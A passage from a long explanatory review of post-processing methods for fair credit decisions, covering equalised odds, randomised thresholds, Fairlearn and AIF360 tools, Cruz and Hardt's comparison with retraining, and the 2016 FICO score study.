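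No lender has R* itself, so the second result covers a score R̂ that approximates it. Hardt and colleagues measure the distance between two scores by taking, for each combination of group and outcome, the share of people above a threshold under each score. The largest difference at any threshold, in any combination, is the conditional Kolmogorov distance, d_K. They prove that some equalised odds rule derived from R̂ satisfies

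expected loss ≤ expected loss of the best equalised odds rule + 2√2 · d_K(R̂, R*).

The constant 2√2 comes from a geometric argument. Switching from R* to R̂ changes each error rate by at most d_K, and so moves a point on a group's ROC curve by at most √2 · d_K. Hardt and colleagues show that the groups still share a point within 2d_K of the best one. If the loss from any mistake is at most 1, using that point instead of the best one adds at most √2 × 2d_K to the expected loss.

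This is reassuring only when the score is very good. With a distance of 0.05, the bound is 0.14 per applicant if the worse mistake costs 1, or 0.57 if it costs 4, as in the portfolio, where the original model earns only 0.36 per applicant. Using the portfolio's actual mix of repayers and defaulters tightens the bound to about 0.15, which is still nearly as much as the 0.175 per applicant that the equalised odds rule earns. A lender also can't calculate the distance, because it doesn't know R*.

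American credit scores also differ from R* by design, because they leave out race and sex even where these would help to predict repayment. Unless the other features make up for the omission, even a perfectly trained score will be some distance from R*. The first result also does not extend to a lender that corrects only yes/no decisions. Tang and Zhang prove that, in this case, training a model under the constraint is never worse than correcting its decisions afterwards, and can be better.

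### The objection to deciding by lot

Many people find it unfair that two identical applicants can get different answers. In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) make identical treatment of identical people one of their two basic requirements for a classifier. If 100 people have the same recorded features and exactly 50 would repay, O'Neill and Costello would have the classifier make no prediction, since either answer would be wrong for half of them. A lender could pass such applications to a member of staff, who would still have to decide.

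Far more applicants are subject to a random draw than have their decisions changed. In the portfolio, enforcing equalised odds changes about 230 decisions, but the draw includes all 720 people the model approves in group A and all 660 it refuses in group B, or 69% of applicants.

Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, add that a lottery wastes information the lender already has, and that people lose out through bad luck rather than because the lender was most uncertain about them. Pinzón and colleagues argue that chance is sometimes the only fair way to distribute something limited and indivisible, and *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) also supports randomisation in its title. That defence applies when a lender has a fixed sum to lend and too many good applicants, but nothing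 is scarce in the portfolio, where the lender turns away 112 repayers in group A only to make its error rates match.

Lotteries are also open to manipulation. Tang and Zhang warn that misuse could turn random predictions into deterministic ones, which would generally be unfair. For example, applicants could reapply. Someone in group B whom the model refuses has a one in six chance of approval on each attempt, but a 42% chance of at least one approval in three attempts. If people could reapply without limit, everyone in group B would eventually get a loan, and so would everyone in group A whom the model approves. The gap in false positive rates would then be 0.76, compared with 0.20 before the correction.

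A lender can prevent this by replacing the random draw with a hash function, a calculation that turns an application into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same data. The lender approves the application if the number falls below a cut-off. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) combines this with a second hash function that tends to group similar people, so that they usually get the same decision. Identical applicants then get identical decisions, but the outcome may still depend on a detail unrelated to repayment.

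Another option is to drop the randomisation and accept approximate equality. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) notes that a deterministic classifier may be less accurate or mildly violate the constraint. Fairlearn's post-processing tool lets users relax other criteria but not equalised odds.

Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, keep the lottery but change applicants' chances in it. They applied the two-threshold rule to the Federal Reserve's credit data, where scores run from 0 to 100. A white applicant with a score of 25 had the same 50% chance of a loan as one with 49.5, despite being 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with 24.5 had no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. Black applicants between their own two thresholds had a 97.2% chance,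 which no white applicant had. Small and colleagues regard this difference between the groups as a separate kind of unfairness. They propose a criterion, "individual odds", under which any chance of approval found in one group must also be found in every other.

To fix this, they let the chance rise continuously with the score, from 0 at the lower threshold to 1 at the upper one. This amounts to drawing the threshold from a continuous range instead of two values, which is how *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) sets up its randomised classifiers. With the new curves, the white applicant who scored 49.5 was 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one who scored 25. Equalised odds still held almost exactly, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.016 percentage points in any group.

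The unchanged accuracy is a matter of arithmetic. A group's TPR, FPR and repayment rate determine its accuracy, so all rules that reach the same point are equally accurate. Three different lotteries would bring the first group in the earlier score example to (0.20, 0.65):

| Score | Repayers | Defaulters | Chance with two thresholds | Chance with Fairlearn's method | Chance that rises with the score |
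|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 700 | 50 | 5 | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| 650 to 700 | 30 | 15 | 33% | 80% | 42% |
| 600 to 650 | 15 | 30 | 33% | 5% | 12% |
| 600 or less | 5 | 50 | 0% | 5% | 10% |

Fairlearn's method ignores the scores of a random quarter of the group and approves a fifth of that quarter, so even the highest-scoring applicants can be rejected. In its hospital example, the method ignores the scores of 44.5% of Asian patients, the group with the highest ROC curve. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) also mixes a good rule with a random one, and argues that Hardt and colleagues limited the rates they could reach by treating changes to yes/no decisions separately from the search for thresholds.

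The last column follows Small and colleagues' principle in coarse steps. Higher scores always bring a better chance, but the lender has to extend the lottery to people below 600, so 145 people now face a draw instead of 90. If the lender had limited the lottery to scores between 600 and 700, favouring the better applicants there would have made its decisions too accurate to match the other group.

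Small and colleagues answer the complaint that people with very different scores have the same chance of approval, but not the complaint that identical people get different decisions. Their curves can also be steep enough that a single point of score changes a black applicant's chance by as much as 9 to 42 percentage points, depending on the curve, compared with 3 to 9 for a white applicant. Hispanic applicants, whose ROC curve was the lowest at the chosen point, kept a single threshold of 30. Their chance is always 0% or 100%, never the intermediate values that other groups have, so individual odds fails on its own definition. But an ordinary credit threshold also takes applicants from 0% to 100% at a single point, so lenders that already use one can't object to the lottery because small differences in score change an applicant's chance so much.

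Noriega-Campero and colleagues propose collecting different amounts of information about different groups so that no lottery is needed. Using a survey of 70,305 Mexican households, they predicted which households were poor and reached equalised odds by varying how many survey answers they used for each group. In a related test that required calibration and equal opportunity, both groups had substantially lower error rates than under a lottery that used the same average amount of information.

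That comparison assumes every piece of information has a cost. A lender that buys a full credit report gets all of its contents at once, and ignoring part of it for one group would waste information just as a lottery does. The method makes more sense if the lender can ask for extra documents, such as bank statements, from applicants whose credit files contain little information. Those applicants would have to do more work and give up more privacy than others to get the same loan.

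## Later post-processing methods and the comparison with retraining

The 2016 procedure gives up calibration when repayment rates differ, cannot enforce predictive parity, and takes no account of how many loans a lender can afford to make. Researchers have since designed other post-processing methods around these weaknesses. Five of them compare as follows:

| Method | Criterion | Needed to fit the rule | Needed for each decision | Random draw |
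|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject option classification | Approximate demographic parity, equal opportunity or average odds | Scores and groups, plus outcomes unless the criterion is demographic parity | Score and group | No |
| Calibrated equalised odds | Calibration and one equal error cost | Calibrated scores, groups, outcomes | Score and group | Yes |
| LinearPost | Demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalised odds, within a tolerance | Scores, and groups or estimates of them | Score, and group or an estimate of it | Slight, but larger for equalised odds |
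| Direct intervention on operating characteristics | Several criteria at once, including predictive parity, within a tolerance | Scores, groups, outcomes | Score and group | Yes |
| Single threshold under a cap | A penalty for unequal true positive rates | Scores, groups, outcomes | Score | No |

### Relabelling applicants near the threshold

Reject option classification changes only the decisions that the model was least sure about. Kamiran, Karim and Zhang proposed it in 2012, and Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018) returned to it in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*. The method is based on the idea that discrimination is most likely to affect people close to the decision boundary. The lender chooses a band around its threshold and, within that band, approves everyone in the disadvantaged group and refuses everyone in the other group.

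If the threshold is an 80% chance of repayment and the band extends ten percentage points either way, the lender in effect applies a threshold of 90% to group A and 70% to group B, as in the earlier example of demographic parity. If 80% is also the break-even probability, each changed decision costs at most 0.5. In the two-group portfolio, approving randomly chosen refused applicants from group B cost an average of 2.64 each. The saving comes from using a score to choose which decisions to change, so any method that sets group thresholds on a score can achieve it.

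AIF360, IBM's open-source fairness library, searches for the band automatically. It tries 100 thresholds and 50 widths, and by default looks for a gap between −0.05 and 0.05. The gap can be in approval rates, true positive rates (TPR), or "average odds", the average of the gaps in TPR and false positive rates (FPR). Average odds is a weak substitute for equalised odds because opposite gaps cancel out. If one group's TPR is ten points higher than the other's and its FPR is ten points lower, the average odds difference is zero.

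The Alan Turing Institute's *Reject Option Classification* warns that the method can't correct bias in confident predictions and that the width of the band in which it changes decisions is a matter of judgement. If a biased model gives a creditworthy applicant a 30% chance of repaying, a band from 70% to 90% won't help them.

### Keeping calibration and equalising one cost

Some lenders, such as those that use scores to set interest rates, need calibrated scores, so that a given score corresponds to the same probability of repayment in every group. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) showed that when groups have different repayment rates, a calibrated but imperfect score can equalise one error cost between them but cannot equalise two.

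They measure errors on the scores themselves. A group's generalised false positive rate is the average score of its defaulters. Its generalised false negative rate is 1 minus the average score of its repayers. The lender equalises either of these or a weighted sum of both. If the score is calibrated and p is the group's repayment rate, then

generalised false negative rate = (1 − p)/p × generalised false positive rate,

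so the two rates rise and fall together.

The method worsens the scores of the group with the lower cost. It picks a random share α of that group and replaces each person's score with the group's repayment rate. Calibration survives because people picked at random do repay at that rate on average. The share is

α = (higher cost − lower cost) / (cost if the whole lower-cost group received its average − lower cost).

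Suppose a lender wants to equalise generalised false negative rates, which are 0.10 in a group where 80% repay and 0.16 in a group where 75% repay. Giving everyone in the first group a score of 80% would raise its rate to 0.20. To raise it only to 0.16, the lender would give that score to a fraction α = 0.06/0.10, or 60%, of the group, ignoring what else it knows about those applicants. The first group's generalised false positive rate would then rise from 0.40 to 0.64, while the second group's would stay at 0.48. The gap in false positive rates would double, and the first group would now have the higher rate.

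Often no value of α is large enough to equalise the groups' error rates. With the two-level score from the discussion of infra-marginality, the generalised false negative rate is 0.15 in group A and 0.42 in group B. Even if the lender ignored everything it knew about group A, that group's rate would rise only to 0.20. Equalising false positive rates fails in the same way.

Pleiss and colleagues tested the method on three data sets. On income data, it equalised false negative rates between men and women but widened the gap in false positive rates. On heart disease data, where a false negative counted three times as much as a false positive, the two age groups already had nearly equal costs, so the method had little to change. On COMPAS, it could not equalise false positive rates. Pleiss and colleagues find the method unsatisfactory because it helps nobody in the worse-off group and withholds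 information about randomly chosen people. But they prove that no other method can keep calibration and equalise the cost with fewer errors. They advise practitioners to choose either calibration or equal error rates.

Equal average scores also do not guarantee equal approval rates among repayers once the lender applies a threshold. In the example above, everyone whose score the lender withheld is given 80% instead. All of them get a loan if the threshold is 50%, AIF360's default, and none do if it is 85%.

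### Adding a fairness cost to each decision

Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, cover demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds with one method, LinearPost. It has four steps:

- Estimate each applicant's chance of repaying, and from it the risk that approving or refusing them would be a mistake.
- Estimate the chance that the applicant belongs to each group. If the lender records the protected attribute and wants demographic parity, this is simply 0 or 1. For equalised odds, the relevant groups are combinations such as "in group B and would repay", so the lender estimates the chances from the score.
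- Solve a linear program on past applications to find how much to add to or subtract from the risk of each decision for each group.
- Make the decision with the lower adjusted risk.

For demographic parity with known groups, this produces an ordinary threshold for each group. If the lender doesn't know an applicant's group, the threshold is an average of the group thresholds, weighted by the applicant's chance of belonging to each. With fitted thresholds of 90% and 70%, an applicant with a 30% chance of being in the first group has a threshold of 76%.

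LinearPost adds a tiny random number to each risk to break ties. For demographic parity, this affects only people almost exactly at a threshold. For equalised odds, the rule magnifies the noise in any group whose ROC curve is too high, until that group's error rates match those of the other groups. The noise then works like the 2016 lottery. A lender that wants a deterministic rule can remove the noise and accept a small gap between groups.

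The linear program uses the score's own probabilities instead of recorded outcomes, so a lender can include the applicants it refused. But the lender then has to trust the score's probabilities for those applicants, even though it usually trained the score only on approved borrowers.

Xian and Zhao also bound how much an imperfect score can raise the error rate. For demographic parity with known groups, and ignoring sampling error, the rule's error rate exceeds the best possible by at most twice the average error in the probabilities. If the probabilities are off by three percentage points on average, the rule makes at most six extra mistakes per 100 applicants.

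### Enforcing several criteria at once

LinearPost can't enforce predictive parity, because that criterion concerns the repayment rate among approved applicants. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* handles it by choosing each group's TPR and FPR before building a decision rule. The lender draws each group's ROC curve and picks one point in the convex hull of each, minimising the total loss while keeping every gap within its tolerance.

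Approval rates and error rates are linear in the true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR), but positive predictive value (PPV) is a ratio and so is not. The method therefore fixes PPV at a target, such as 90%, which makes the constraint linear. It solves a linear program for each of many targets and keeps the best solution. It then mixes threshold rules with random decisions to reach the chosen TPRs and FPRs, using the mixture that changes the fewest decisions.

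The paper reports that enforcing demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together, with a tolerance of 0.05, reduced accuracy from 68% to 61% on COMPAS and from 79% to 69% on census income data with five groups. A rule fitted to the test data itself did hardly better than the new method, so the constraints caused nearly all of the loss. LinearPost lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on the income data when enforcing equalised odds alone. The earlier method of Hsu and colleagues left a gap of 26 points in demographic parity on COMPAS, which weakens the case that small tolerances make the criteria compatible with little loss of accuracy.

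Another test on the income data required equal opportunity, predictive parity and equal repayment rates among refused applicants, each within 0.10. Accuracy fell from 78% to 57%. The gap in false positive rates, which this test did not constrain, grew from 9 to 57 percentage points.

### Choosing a threshold under a fixed budget

Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, start from a limit on how many people a decision-maker can select. For a lender, this would be a cap on approvals. Their method first finds the single threshold that minimises

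α × (1 − TPR) + β × FPR + γ × (gap in TPR between groups),

where the weights α, β and γ express the decision-maker's priorities. If that threshold would select too many people, the method raises it until the number fits the cap. The method needs group labels only for fitting, because everyone faces the same threshold. Singh and colleagues chose this design to avoid legal objections to group thresholds.

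The cap determined the threshold in 81% of 9,000 tests on income, COMPAS and diabetes data, and in those cases the fairness weight γ had no effect. On income data with a cap of 25%, the method reached a true positive rate of 0.70 but left a gap of 0.25 between men and women. The method is therefore mainly a way of staying within a budget.

Singh and colleagues report that equalised odds under the same cap did no better than random selection, and conclude that strict fairness often neutralises the predictions when capacity is tight. With an informative model, equalised odds can do better than random selection even under a cap. In the two-group portfolio, the equalised odds rule approves 1,050 people. A lender that could fund only 500 loans could pick 500 of them at random, preserving equalised odds and reaching a third of all repayers. A lottery among all 2,000 applicants would reach a quarter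 of repayers. The result from Singh and colleagues is therefore weak evidence against equalised odds, and none of their data concerns loans.

### What Fairlearn and AIF360 implement

Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer sets group thresholds for demographic parity, equalised odds, or equality of a single error rate. It uses a classifier's scores by default but also accepts yes/no outputs, which were the default before version 0.10. Older experiments that used the default settings therefore discarded the ranking of applicants, which put post-processing at a disadvantage.

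AIF360 has three post-processing tools. Reject option classification and calibrated equalised odds both take scores as input, and AIF360's version of calibrated equalised odds requires exactly two groups. The equalised odds tool takes yes/no outputs and solves for four probabilities, as in the portfolio example.

Neither Fairlearn's nor AIF360's equalised odds tool lets a lender enter the cost of a default. Fairlearn's maximises either accuracy or balanced accuracy, which is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR. The code for AIF360's tool, Pleiss's *eq_odds_postprocessing.py* (2018), minimises the sum of FPR − TPR over the two groups, which under equalised odds is the same as maximising balanced accuracy. In the portfolio, AIF360's tool would set a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.2 however much a default cost, even if the cost were so high that the lender would do better to refuse everyone.

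AIF360's code also randomises by batch. It multiplies the number of refused applicants in a group by the fitted probability, rounds down, and approves that many at random. With 660 refused applicants in group B and a probability of one sixth, it approves 110. With a single refused applicant, it rounds one sixth down to zero and approves no one. A lender that processed applications one at a time would therefore get the original model's decisions unchanged.

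### A case where correction afterwards fails

Researchers disagree about how much a lender loses by correcting a model's output instead of retraining the model. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed a case where the loss is nearly as large as it could be. Their model has a protected attribute and one other feature, both of which predict the outcome well, but the attribute predicts it slightly better. Here is a version with 4,000 loan applicants, where the other feature is a good or bad payment record:

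| Group | Payment record | Would repay | Would default | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | 1,710 | 10 | 99.4% |
| A | Bad | 190 | 90 | 67.9% |
| B | Good | 90 | 190 | 32.1% |
| B | Bad | 10 | 1,710 | 0.6% |

The most accurate yes/no model approves everyone in group A and refuses everyone in group B, and is right 95% of the time. Its output depends only on the applicant's group, so a lender that corrects it for equalised odds can only approve the same random share of each group, which is right 50% of the time. Approving everyone with a good payment record would be right 90% of the time, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 in both groups.

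This does not contradict the 2016 theorem, which concerns a lender that has the true repayment probabilities. With the last column of the table, the lender can set a threshold of 80% for group A and 20% for group B to approve exactly the people with good records. A model trained to minimise squared error needs to learn these probabilities if nothing restricts its form, but a model trained only to get the most yes/no answers right does not.

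Woodworth and colleagues therefore restricted the model to one feature. The best such model by squared error still uses the protected attribute, giving everyone in group A a score of 95% and everyone in group B a score of 5%. Correction again leaves only a constant prediction, with a squared error of 0.25, whereas a model that used payment records instead would have had an error of 0.09. The theorem doesn't cover this case either, because the restricted model's scores are far from the true probabilities.

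The example only works if the protected attribute is available to the model and is the best single predictor, so it applies less directly to credit scores that leave out race and sex. But a small scorecard could still use a feature that closely tracks group membership instead of one that would have worked equally well for everyone.

Woodworth and colleagues conclude that fairness has to be built into training. Their procedure trains a model on half of the data under an approximate fairness constraint, then post-processes it on the other half. They also prove that finding the best fair yes/no classifier is computationally intractable in general.

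Later work narrowed the disagreement. Xian and Zhao cite a 2023 result by Globus-Harris and colleagues that post-processing matches constrained training if the original score is multicalibrated. Roughly, this means that the score's probabilities are right on average in every subgroup that the competing models could single out. The restricted score above fails this test, because people in group A with bad records repay 68% of the time rather than 95%. How much a lender loses by not retraining therefore depends on how well calibrated its score is within these subgroups.

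### Unprocessing 11,000 models

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested whether such failures occur in real data. Hardt also co-authored the 2016 procedure. Cruz and Hardt argue that two confounders had made post-processing look worse than it was.

Comparisons of post-processing with retraining had two confounders. First, studies compared methods built on different underlying models. A method that changes training may produce better scores for reasons unrelated to fairness, such as more computation. Exponentiated gradient, a popular method, took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model. Second, post-processing usually enforced exact equality, while its competitors left a gap. If a retrained model is 79% accurate with a gap of 0.03 and a post-processed one is 78% accurate with no gap, neither is clearly better.

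Cruz and Hardt "unprocess" each fairness-trained model so that differences between underlying models don't affect the comparison. They keep the model's scores but replace its decisions, using the group thresholds that maximise accuracy regardless of fairness. This shows how good the scores are. They can then post-process the same scores and compare the result with the original model.

Cruz and Hardt relax equalised odds to remove the difference in gaps. A linear program finds the best point in each group's ROC hull, subject to the groups' TPRs and FPRs each differing by no more than a chosen tolerance. In the two-group portfolio, a tolerance of 0.05 raises the lender's profit from 350 to about 443. The lender keeps seven eighths of the model's approvals in group A instead of five sixths, and approves one eighth of the model's refusals in group B instead of one sixth. With a full score, a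 small tolerance can remove the need for a lottery, as in one of Cruz and Hardt's examples. *Using the RelaxedThresholdOptimizer*, socialfoundations' guide to their software, lists separate settings for the costs of false positives and false negatives.

The experiment covered 11 tasks from six data sets. Five came from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, each tested once with four racial groups and once with two. The sixth was a survey of medical spending. For each task, Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models, 50 from each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. They unprocessed every model, chose the most accurate, and post-processed it at a range of tolerances.

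On every task, this one model matched or beat all 1,000 models at every gap size, within the margin of error. It reached every Pareto-optimal trade-off, meaning one where no other model does better on accuracy or fairness without doing worse on the other.

The result is strong evidence about survey data of this kind, but it has limits that matter for lending:

- **The starting model has to be very good.** All the winners on the census tasks used gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees. Models based on logistic regression, the usual basis of credit scorecards, did not come close on the two tasks that Cruz and Hardt show in most detail. A lender that post-processes an old scorecard can't assume that it is getting the best available trade-off.
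- **Fairness training sometimes produced the best scores.** On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt's advice is to post-process the best model, however it was trained, and this can still involve training many models.
- **Some of the tests were easy.** On two of the tasks with two groups, the most accurate model already had a gap below 0.01, so there was little unfairness for any method to remove.
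- **The experiment did not use loan data or measure profit.** Cruz and Hardt left out German Credit, a common benchmark, because it has only 1,000 records from the 1970s and does not reliably show each person's sex. Their surveys also record everyone's outcome, which a lender's records do not.

Xian and Zhao likewise report that LinearPost did better than existing constrained-training methods when the fairness requirement was strict. But the 2026 review *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* favours constrained training. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* used one of the same census tasks but compared only post-processing methods, so its results do not show whether post-processing works better than constrained training.

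A lender that can't set a different threshold for each group also can't use Cruz and Hardt's method. It could still use constrained training, because a model can learn from group labels during training and then make decisions without them. The experiment did not measure this advantage.

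## The 2016 study of FICO scores

Hardt and colleagues tested their procedure on American credit scores and, unlike Cruz and Hardt in their later experiment, measured its effect on a lender's profit. They compared five ways of setting thresholds for four racial groups. Equal opportunity reduced the lender's profit by about 7% from its maximum, equalised odds by 20% and demographic parity by 30%.

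### Scores, race and default in the data

The data come from the Federal Reserve's 2007 report on credit scoring. TransUnion, one of the three national credit bureaus, supplied the credit records of 301,536 people as of June 2003. About 20% of these people had no score, mostly because they had too few active accounts, although Hardt and colleagues describe the data as 301,536 scores. About 174,000 people have a score, a known outcome and a recorded race in one of the four groups (Asian, non-Hispanic white, Hispanic and black). Roughly three quarters of them are white and a tenth are black.

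The scores in the study are TransRisk scores, which TransUnion designed to predict whether someone will fall seriously behind on at least one existing account. Hardt and colleagues call them FICO scores and plot them from 300 to 850.

The data on race come from applications for Social Security cards. Until 1981 the form offered only "white", "black" and "other", so the Federal Reserve used a statistical model to estimate which earlier applicants would have chosen a category added later, such as Hispanic or Asian, and labelled them accordingly.

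A person counts as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account. Hardt and colleagues give the follow-up period as 18 to 24 months. The Federal Reserve followed people for 18 months, and also counted new debt-collection accounts and public records. By this measure, 28% of all people and 65.9% of black people defaulted. Default on new accounts was much rarer. Among black people who opened an account in the second half of 2003, 21.7% defaulted on a new account.

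### The cut-off of 620

The lender in the study breaks even at a score of 620, where 82% of people do not default on any account. A default therefore costs it about 4.6 times (82/18) what it gains from an applicant who does not default.

The ratio would be far higher if it were based on default on the new loan itself, because the chance of that is only about 2% at that score. A lender that broke even there would have to lose 49 times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan (98/2). Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure because it shows the difference between equalised odds and equal opportunity more clearly. Their profit figures therefore illustrate the criteria rather than estimate what a real lender would pay.

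The broader measure has one practical advantage. People refused by a lender usually have other accounts, and the records show whether they defaulted on those.

### Five lending rules

Each rule sets thresholds to earn as much as possible within its constraint, using the search methods described earlier.

| Rule | How it sets thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | In each group, the score at which 82% of that group's members repay | 100% |
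| Single threshold | One score for everyone, at which 82% of all people repay | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | One score per group, so that the same share of repayers qualifies in each | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Two scores per group with a random draw between them, so that the same shares of repayers and defaulters qualify in each | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | One score per group, so that the same share of each group qualifies | 69.8% |

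To maximise profit, a lender free to use race would generally require a higher score from black applicants, because the Federal Reserve found that they defaulted more often than other people with the same score. Their scores predicted a default rate of 60.3% on any account, but the actual rate was 65.9%. This would add little profit, since a single threshold already earns 99.3% of the maximum. Compared with a single threshold, equal opportunity reduces profit by 6.5%, equalised odds by 19% and demographic parity by 30%.

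These percentages hold only for a break-even repayment rate of 82%. Hardt and colleagues also plotted the shares for other break-even rates, and a lender with different costs would need to use those figures instead.

### Black applicants who would repay

Among people who would repay, black people are much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people under both the single-threshold and maximum-profit rules. Equal opportunity and equalised odds remove this gap by definition.

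Demographic parity reverses the disadvantage of black repayers, making it easier for them to get a loan than for repayers in other groups. This happens because only about 34% of black people in the data avoided default, against 72% of people overall. Suppose the lender approved half of each group. Even if it knew exactly who would repay, 16 of every 50 black applicants it approved would default, because too few would repay to make up half the group. With a real score it would approve even more defaulters, which is why parity is so expensive for the lender.

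Hardt and colleagues found that equalised odds led to more cautious lending than equal opportunity, and so made loans slightly harder to get for repayers of every race. Equal opportunity also costs the lender much less, but it lets minority defaulters get loans more easily than white defaulters do.

### Why equalised odds costs more than twice as much

Equalised odds costs 19.8% of maximum profit, while equal opportunity costs 7.2%. The gap comes from differences between the groups' ROC curves. The curve for white people is the highest, which means the score predicts best for them.

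Under equal opportunity, the lender can approve fewer defaulters in groups for which the score is more accurate. The lender loses this advantage under equalised odds, because every group is limited to the lowest ROC curve.

Suppose that approving 80% of repayers means approving 10% of defaulters in a large group and 20% in a small one. Equal opportunity allows this, but under equalised odds a lender that still approved 80% of repayers would have to approve 20% of defaulters in both groups. If the large group has 800 repayers and 200 defaulters, the lender makes 20 more bad loans there, and at a cost ratio of 4.6 its profit from that group falls from about 549 to 458. Its profit from the small group does not change. The lender can reduce this loss by lending less to both groups, which fits the caution that Hardt and colleagues observed. In their data, the well-predicted group is about three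 quarters of the population, so the loss applies to most of the lender's business.

### Why the two-group portfolio gives a different ranking

In the two-group portfolio, the lender kept 65% of its original profit under demographic parity and 49% under equalised odds. Equal opportunity again reduced profit least, with the lender keeping 84%.

Part of the reason is that the portfolio's lender has only a yes/no model and must choose at random among the people it refused. If the lender had a score whose ROC curve, in both groups, ran through both of the model's original points, (0.24, 0.84) and (0.04, 0.64), it could satisfy equalised odds by using (0.04, 0.64) for everyone. It would still make its original profit of 720, because lending to group A earns 480 at either point. Demographic parity would still reduce profit, to about 554, with the best common approval rate again at 34%.

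Which constraint costs the lender more depends on the data. The cost of equalised odds depends mainly on how far apart the groups' ROC curves are, and the cost of demographic parity on how far apart their repayment rates are. In the credit score data, repayment rates are very far apart, while the Federal Reserve found that scores separated good borrowers from bad ones to a similar degree in every group. Demographic parity should cost more under those conditions. Equalised odds could cost more for a lender whose score worked very badly for one group but whose groups repaid at similar rates.

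### Limits of group-level data

Hardt and colleagues had no individual records, only the share of each group below each score, the share that repaid at each score, and the size of each group. They could move thresholds but not retrain the score, so their results can't show whether a different model would have met the same criteria with a smaller loss of profit. They also could not check the effects on smaller groups, such as young black women. They calculated profits from the same distributions that they used to set the thresholds, so the results leave out the sampling error described earlier.

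The study also treats everyone with a score as an applicant for an identical loan. In practice, people choose whether to apply, and a lender that accepted riskier people would probably charge them more or lend them less. Some applicants would go to competitors, and others might apply only because the rules had changed. Hardt and colleagues did not model any of this. They also did not model how loans change borrowers' scores, which later researchers simulated using the same data.

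The scores date from 2003, before the financial crisis, but the racial gap has lasted. In a preliminary draft, *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, English and colleagues (2025) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 20 million people. In 2020, white people averaged 719 and black people 621 on a newer score, VantageScore 4.0. Among borrowers with a score of 650, 61% of black borrowers and 47% of white borrowers fell seriously behind on payments within four years. Yet among people who did not fall behind, black people's scores had been about 40 points lower on average than white people's.

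The same scores therefore look too high for black borrowers when judged by calibration and too low when judged by equal error rates, as one would expect from the impossibility results. This pattern supports the 2016 finding that a single threshold rejects more of the black borrowers who would repay, but it doesn't show that the study's profit percentages still hold.

### Do scores predict less well for minority borrowers?

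Hardt and colleagues interpret the lower ROC curves as evidence that the score is less accurate for minorities. Their argument that the lender should bear the cost depends on this interpretation, because a lender can improve an inaccurate score.

A group's curve can also be lower because its members' chances of repaying vary less, even if the lender knows each person's true chance. For example, two groups might each have a 65% repayment rate. In the first, half the people have a 95% chance of repaying and half have a 35% chance. In the second, the chances are 75% and 55%. If the lender approves the better half of each group, it approves 73% of repayers and 7% of defaulters in the first group, but 58% of repayers and 36% of defaulters in the second, so the second group's curve is lower.

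Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, tried to separate these causes. They studied mortgage applicants, using TransUnion records and the commercial score VantageScore 3.0. To include people whom lenders had rejected, they measured default on applicants' credit cards, car loans and home-equity loans over the following two years. The area under the ROC curve was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

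They then tested whether better modelling would close the gap. They trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, first on all groups together and then on each group separately, and also tried giving each group equal weight. None of this changed the gap much, with either logistic regression or machine learning. So the gap does not seem to be caused by using one formula for everyone, or by minorities being a small part of the training data.

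The contents of the credit files mattered much more. The area under the curve was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Scores were also less accurate for people who had already defaulted. Such differences in credit files accounted for roughly half of the gap in accuracy. The rest was concentrated among people with no past defaults. Adding payday-loan records did not reduce it, and Blattner and Nelson suggest that some of it may reflect less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to predict.

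Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, agree that a widely used commercial score works less well for young, low-income and minority borrowers, but are more hopeful that better modelling can help. They trained a model combining a neural network with boosted decision trees on 79 features from Experian credit files. Its average area under the curve was about 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the commercial score, and accuracy improved most for the groups the commercial score worked least well for. They attribute this to better predictions for people with thin files or past defaults, the same people whose files Blattner and Nelson found uninformative.

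The two results conflict less than they appear to. Blattner and Nelson's models were only about as accurate as the commercial score, so they could not show what a much better model would do. Blattner and Nelson also studied mortgage applicants, whereas Albanesi and Vamossy drew their sample from everyone with an Experian file. Blattner and Nelson's evidence on race is somewhat more direct, because they inferred each person's race from their name and address, while Albanesi and Vamossy's records give only a zip code. Neither study shows that modelling alone can make scores equally accurate for every group.

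The cause of the gap determines whether a lender's extra cost under equalised odds can fall. If Albanesi and Vamossy are right, the lender could recover some of its lost profit by adopting a better model, which is the response Hardt and colleagues want to encourage. If thin files are the main problem, the lender would need new information, such as records of rent payments, and might depend on landlords and other lenders to report it. Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores would close up to half of the gap in mortgage approval rates. But if defaults are inherently harder to predict in one group, no investment would raise that group's curve to the level of the others, and the extra cost would remain.

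## Experiments on consumer loan datasets

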